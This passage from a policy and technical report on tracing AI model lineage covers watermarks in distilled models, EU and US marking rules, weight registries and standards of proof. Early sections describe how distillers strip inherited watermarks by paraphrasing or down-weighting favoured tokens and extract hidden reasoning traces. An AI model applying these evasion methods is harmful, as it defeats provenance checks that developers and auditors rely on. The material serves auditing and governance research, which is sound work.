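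The other two methods first work out part of the watermark's pattern. The distiller trains a student on marked answers and checks which tokens have become more likely. If "overcast" is now more likely after "looked", the watermark probably favours it there. The distiller can then paraphrase the training answers to avoid the favoured tokens, or leave the student as it is and lower those tokens' scores whenever it generates text. Pan and colleagues report that both targeted methods completely removed the inherited watermark, and that adjusting the scores preserved what the student had learned.

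That last method acts outside the weights, like an ordinary output watermark in reverse. It would protect a company that sells the student only as a service. If the company published the student's weights, anyone could run them without the adjustment and the trace would reappear. Paraphrasing the training answers protects for longer, but perhaps not completely. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting the answers before distillation hid the trace from their black-box test, but a test of the weights could still detect some of it.

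### Marks in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are particularly valuable to a distiller because the student model can learn a method from them as well as an answer. They are also long, so there is more text in which to embed a watermark. Many developers now show customers only the answer or a short summary instead of the full trace.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces hasn't solved the problem of distillation. Chang and colleagues cite one study that extracted hidden traces at scale from the encrypted blocks that some services return. They cite another in which researchers used answers and summaries to write artificial traces, and training on these gave much of the benefit of training on the originals. The second approach makes auditing harder. If the distiller's own model writes the reasoning, any mark in the teacher's hidden reasoning never reaches the student, so only a mark in the visible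 answer or summary can.

A developer that shows its model's reasoning can rewrite it first. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each reasoning trace while keeping the answer correct and the argument coherent. They wanted to make the traces less useful for training and to plant a signature that a student model would pick up. Simple rewriting instructions achieved the first aim without making the teacher model's own results any worse. Their tests detected the signature in students very reliably, with almost no false alarms.

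The two purposes partly conflict. A student that learns little from the traces is less of a threat to the developer, but it may pick up less of the signature. A developer that mainly wants proof of distillation might prefer to leave the traces useful.

### When the student receives only scores

A distiller can train a student on the teacher's scores instead of its text. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a student writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The student can learn Claude's judgement of good work from such scores.

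An ordinary text watermark can mark almost nothing when the output is only a grade. A grade of "7" is one token, and the watermark could at most affect the choice between 7 and 8 when Claude was about equally likely to give either. A longer reply contains more text to mark, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillers who ask the grading model to explain its criteria and how it finds errors. But if the distiller trains only on the number, any watermark in the explanation is lost.

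To pass a mark through the scores themselves, the developer would have to tie each score to the answer's wording. Suppose the student writes two equally good answers, and one contains more tokens that are green under a secret key. If the teacher scores that answer slightly higher, training will push the student towards green tokens. Over thousands of comparisons, the student could come to use more green tokens in its own text, and the developer could check for this with a normal green-list test.

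The bonus would harm honest customers, who pay for grades based on quality. A small bonus might be undetectable amid the natural variation in scores, and a large one would make the grades worse. The developer would also need to know which requests were for grading. WM-Basin's results can't show how well this would work, because its students all learned from the teacher's text. The reinforcement learning in the table above came after distillation and didn't use the teacher's scores.

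### What a match proves

Chang and colleagues treat a match as evidence that the suspect was distilled from the teacher. In their experiments, the students could not have learned the key's pattern any other way. Outside the laboratory, Claude's customers post some of its watermarked text on blogs, forums and code sites, so a company that trains on a large web crawl will collect some of it without ever sending Claude a prompt.

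WM-Basin's lack of sensitivity helps protect developers who trained on Claude's text innocently. The test did no better than chance when 10% of the training answers were marked, so a small amount of Claude's text in a web crawl probably wouldn't trigger it. The white-box test is more likely to flag these developers, because it can detect the watermark when only 5% of the text is marked.

The developer of a student trained entirely on watermarked text may still be innocent. People publish large collections of model-written answers for others to train on, such as OpenR1-Math-220k, the maths collection that Hugging Face released and the *Watermark Basins* experiments used. If someone had filled such a collection with Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms, a company that downloaded it in good faith could produce a student that every test in this section flags. The tests would correctly identify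 the source of the training data, but not who collected it.

No statistical test can determine whether distillation was permitted. Some developers let anyone train on their models' outputs, while others forbid it in their terms of use. It is unsettled whether breaking those terms is unlawful. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance, quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), believes that US companies turned to lobbying instead of lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law gives them a clear basis to sue.

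Logs and watermarks could each provide evidence that the other lacks. Logs may show that a company's staff collected millions of programming answers, and a watermark match may show that the company's next model learned from marked programming answers. A developer could strengthen the link by switching suspected accounts to a watermark key that it uses nowhere else. If a student model later matched that key, text from the developer's ordinary customers couldn't explain the match. This evidence would be weaker for resellers' accounts, because their honest customers would also get answers marked with the special key and might post them online.

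Watermarking suspected distillers' answers with a special key would also be milder than lowering the answers' quality, which the US agencies suggest. With a distortion-free watermark, a wrongly suspected customer would get answers about as good as everyone else's.

As with planted answers, the developer should publish a hash of each key before the suspect model appears. Otherwise it could generate 1,000 keys afterwards and claim to have used the one that best fits the suspect model.

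## Laws and institutions that would use these tools

If an auditor finds evidence that a suspect model descends from model A, or was trained on A's answers, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and what the law allows. Current law mostly deals with the simpler problem of letting people find out that a machine made something. The EU and California require companies to mark AI-generated content, but the mark doesn't have to identify the checkpoint that produced it.

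### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video. It requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

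The Act doesn't specify a method, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in June that does. The European Commission explains that companies that sign can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission's (2026) list shows that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on it. The Act still applies to them if people in the EU use their systems.

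For most kinds of content, the Code requires two layers of marking, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and that texts under 200 tokens don't need one. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, has said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. In the earlier worked example, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate caught a little under 60% of marked 200-token texts. A provider could therefore mark a text just above the threshold, as the Code requires, and its own detector could easily miss the watermark.

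The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, single words and messages between machines. The final version also exempts translations, and outputs that stay within closed business systems with suitable safeguards, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Anthropic does more than the guidelines require by marking Claude's translations worldwide. OpenAI's text watermark, introduced in 2026, applies only in the EU unless a user opts in, according to a later revision of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025). The lack of a watermark in text from outside the EU is therefore only weak evidence that an OpenAI model didn't write it.

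Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. For plain text, where detection is less reliable, the Code restricts access to specialists, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that nobody has to try each one in turn. However, checking a text with more detectors raises the chance of a false positive. If a service checked each text against 100 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 10% of human-written texts would trigger at least one.

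The Code's optional metadata, which can include the identifier and version of the underlying model, is the closest it comes to identifying a checkpoint. But the provider chooses that label and could keep it after changing the weights, whereas a hash of the weights would change. Plain text can't carry the label. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encouraged providers to let users download a signed certificate with a text, linking the text to the system that wrote it. Adding a hash of the weights to such a certificate would make it useful for tracing.

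### Who has to mark the output of an open model

The first draft of the Code went further on open-weight models, suggesting that their developers encode marks in the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters to clarify that the duty fell on system providers, but wanted to keep the underlying requirement because companies further down the chain would depend on it. After the second draft, WITNESS still listed open-weight models among the four areas that needed strengthening.

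The final Code encourages but does not require model developers to build in marks. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that this fits the Act, because Article 50 covers AI systems, not the models inside them. The approach also fits the technical evidence, since users who fine-tune a model even briefly can accidentally make a trained-in mark undetectable in most short texts.

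If A is an open model and the law firm sells its fine-tuned version as a service, the firm must mark the output. It can use a mark supplied by A's developer but remains responsible if that mark doesn't work, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Open-source systems have no general exemption, but authorities are unlikely to notice if someone runs A privately without a watermark.

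### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring lineage records. It makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and the origin of the data, but it doesn't have to include a hash of the weights.

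The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking, includes a documentation form with two entries that would help an auditor. In one, developers provide evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, where available. In the other, they list the earlier models they built on. However, the Code is voluntary, the form identifies parent models by name and version, and developers don't have to publish the completed form.

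The Act also exempts many models that an auditor would want to trace. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

That threshold is very high. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. If A's developer trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning A on 100 million tokens of contracts would take the law firm about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. Quantization and simple merging need almost no training. The guidelines would therefore require no documentation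 for any of A's three descendants in the earlier example.

These rules make sense if the aim is to spare small companies the paperwork required of a large developer. But they leave out nearly all the records between the original model and the one an auditor finds, and a model's lineage can't be traced past the first missing record. A much lighter duty, only to name the parent model and give its hash, could fill those gaps.

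### US rules

California's AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in these files giving the provider's name and the system's version number. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. California later moved the start date to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's.

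Two of its provisions depend on recognising modified models. A provider that licenses its system must require customers to preserve the disclosure feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a customer has disabled it. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly hosting systems that lack the disclosure. A site can read a model's description and test its output, but it has little reason to search for disguised copies because the ban covers only knowing hosting.

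SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report theft of weights that results in death or injury. It does not create a way to recognise those weights if they appear elsewhere.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither measure set up a system for identifying copies of the weights.

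None of these laws, orders and rules requires developers to submit weight hashes to a registry or keep signed lineage records. A developer can comply with all of them without giving auditors a way to recognise its model.

### The argument for enforceable standards

Even for content marks, the law doesn't specify how well they have to work. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue that this allows symbolic compliance, in which companies announce a watermark and take credit for it without ever showing that it survives ordinary use. They note that laws often leave numerical requirements to technical standards. The US Clean Air Act, for example, has the Environmental Protection Agency set pollution limits. Nobody has yet set numerical requirements for watermarks.

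The later revision of their paper includes a small test of Google's SynthID-Text on an open Google model. The detector recognised four of five unedited texts, but none of the ten paraphrases and summaries made from them. Five texts are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Meta's watermarks for images and video, by contrast, survived 19 of 20 similar everyday changes. A single vague requirement that watermarks be robust therefore covers marks that behave very differently.

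Companies also have reasons not to improve their watermarking. If a company publishes its detector, people can use it to check whether they have removed the watermark. If it keeps the detector private, it has to run a secure service and decide who may use it. A company that marks its text may also lose customers to competitors that don't. The EU has reduced the risk of losing customers by applying one rule to everyone. However, Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers still rely largely on their own tests because there are no common benchmarks.

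Nemecek and colleagues propose introducing technical requirements first, then independent audits, then penalties, because regulators can't enforce a benchmark before it is written. They cite the testing of cryptographic products as a precedent. Accredited private laboratories test those products, and the US standards agency NIST validates the results and keeps a public list.

A useful standard for text watermarks would have to specify a false-positive rate, several text lengths and the edits that a watermark must survive. For example, it could require providers to report how many watermarked texts of 200 and 1,000 tokens they detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, before and after a fixed program paraphrases them. It probably shouldn't require a high detection rate for paraphrased text yet, because current schemes might all fall short. Publishing comparable results would still show buyers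 and regulators which watermarks work.

A standard for tracing checkpoints would need separate tests for identity, descent and distillation, with error rates measured on unrelated models as well as unrelated texts.

### Who could hold the registry and the keys

A registry of weight hashes needs an operator that competitors trust. A group of developers would have the technical skills but also an interest in accusing rivals. The EU's AI Office already has the right to see documentation, though developers in the US or China might not want to send it more information. An arrangement like NIST's seems better, with independent laboratories checking submissions and a public body keeping the list. Rival countries could each run their own registry and exchange entries.

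Hashes are easy to share, but they only catch exact copies. To look for descendants, the registry would need at least a sample of the weights, like the one modelDNA reads. Storing complete weights from every developer would create a very attractive target for thieves. It would be safer for developers to keep their weights and send them, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment when a comparison is needed.

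Watermark keys are harder to share, because most can be used to forge a mark as well as detect it. If only the developer holds the key, outsiders have to trust what it reports, but giving a regulator a copy would create a second place from which the key could be stolen.

Secret sharing offers a compromise. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a secret slope, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One custodian alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems work the same way, but with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

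If a regulator, a court and a laboratory each held a share of the key, any two could test a text even if the developer refused to help, and none could forge the mark alone. They should combine their shares inside protected hardware, or the complete key would be exposed the first time they used it. The developer would still have the whole key, since its servers need it to mark text, so the custodians couldn't prevent a dishonest developer from forging evidence. For that reason, the developer should also commit to its keys and planted answers before any dispute begins.

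### Reaching a suspect model abroad

Borders matter least when the suspect model's weights are public, because an auditor can download them from anywhere. Many models from the Chinese companies named in the US distillation advisory have public weights. If a model is available only as a service, the auditor can usually buy access and run black-box tests, although the company may block the account.

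Outsiders need legal power to examine a closed model's weights. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, through its API or other technical means, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The article isn't meant for settling whether one company copied another, and a developer with no business in the EU could ignore the demand. Access to a government's own data centre would depend on a treaty and on monitoring equipment like the gateway described earlier.

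### How much proof to require

Actions that would do more harm if the suspicion is wrong should require stronger evidence. Asking a developer for its training records does little harm, but a fine or a public accusation can do a great deal. The table shows how strongly a test would have to favour descent at each stage. The required probabilities are illustrative, because choosing them is a matter of policy.

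| Consequence | Probability of descent required | Evidence needed in a mass screen (prior odds 1 to 10,000) | Evidence needed if other evidence has made the odds even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | 5% | About 530 to 1 | None |
| Temporary removal from a hosting site | 75% | 30,000 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Penalty | 99% | 990,000 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

In the introductory example, a match favoured descent by 800 to 1. In a mass screen, that would justify only a request for records. If a former employee's testimony had already made the odds even, the same match would justify a penalty. Two independent matches of this strength would together favour descent by 640,000 to 1, still slightly short of the last threshold in a mass screen.

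An authority should require the accuser to state exactly what it claims the match proves, such as that the suspect model descends from model A, shares an ancestor with it or was trained on its answers. The accuser should fix the test and its cut-off before seeing the suspect model's results, and report every test it ran.

### Appeals and responses

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model shows why an accused developer needs a formal way to respond. No neutral body examined both models and issued a ruling, so Huawei couldn't conclusively disprove the public accusation, and Alibaba had no finding to act on.

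In a fair procedure, the accused developer would see the evidence and have its own expert repeat the test. It could also show its early checkpoints and training records to a neutral laboratory without revealing them to the accuser. Missing checkpoints shouldn't count as proof of guilt. If the accusation failed, the registry would correct the entry and notify every site that had used it.

A correct match doesn't by itself make a model illegal, because a descendant of an open model may comply fully with the original's licence. If it doesn't, the original's owner could sue for breach. The owner of stolen weights could bring a trade-secret claim. A hosting site could remove the model under its own rules, and market authorities in the EU could order a company to add missing marks. The legal basis for a claim over distillation is much less certain.

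### The case for a tracing system, and the objections

The strongest reason to build such a system is to warn people about dangerous faults. If A's developer finds that somebody planted a hidden behaviour in the model's training data, operators of the quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions need to know. Most of them have no reason to hide, so simple records would be enough to reach them. A registry could also help an honest developer show that it had a model first, and let a customer check that a download is genuine.

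Some parts of the system raise serious privacy objections. A list of weight hashes contains nothing about users, but storing every answer a service gives is much more intrusive, and the EU's Code leaves such logging optional. Separate watermark keys for each customer would let a provider identify who generated an anonymous document. WITNESS argues that even signed metadata needs clearer protection, because companies disagree about which parts of it are personal data.

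The burden on open development depends on what the rules require. Hashing A takes less than a minute, and software for fine-tuning, merging or quantizing could record the parent's hash automatically. Legal liability for errors would be much harder for a volunteer to bear. Someone who merges five models, two of them with no recorded parent, can't reconstruct a complete history. Requiring one would push hobbyists to give up or invent an answer, so the rules should let them write "unknown" where a parent wasn't recorded.

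False accusations would affect people who use models as well as developers. OpenAI has worried that text watermarks could stigmatise non-native English speakers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). An essay that a student corrected or translated with a chatbot may contain a genuine watermark, which a teacher may wrongly treat as proof of cheating. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the watermark really is in the text.

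The last objection is that only honest people would comply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the broadest assessment of this objection. It rates twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

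The ratings measure whether the technology exists, so they don't show that fifteen are ready for a regulator to use. Ansari assesses separately whether the technology withstands attack, and finds that it does only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning also removes controls built into a model, although a platform can keep its external ones.

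The ratings involve much judgement. Ansari assigned them using evidence from four vendors, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. The weighted agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but it fell to 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally. The finding about states is more convincing than any single rating, because a state that controls the hardware, the logs and the building can interfere with almost everything an inspector relies on.

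A tracing system should therefore start with the uses that don't require catching a determined opponent. Developers could publish signed hashes of their released weights, and hosting sites could record each model's parents by hash and pass on warnings to its descendants. Hosting sites could do this without holding anyone's secret keys or logging conversations. Rules that punish people on the basis of statistical matches should wait until independent laboratories have measured the error rates, including on deliberately disguised models.
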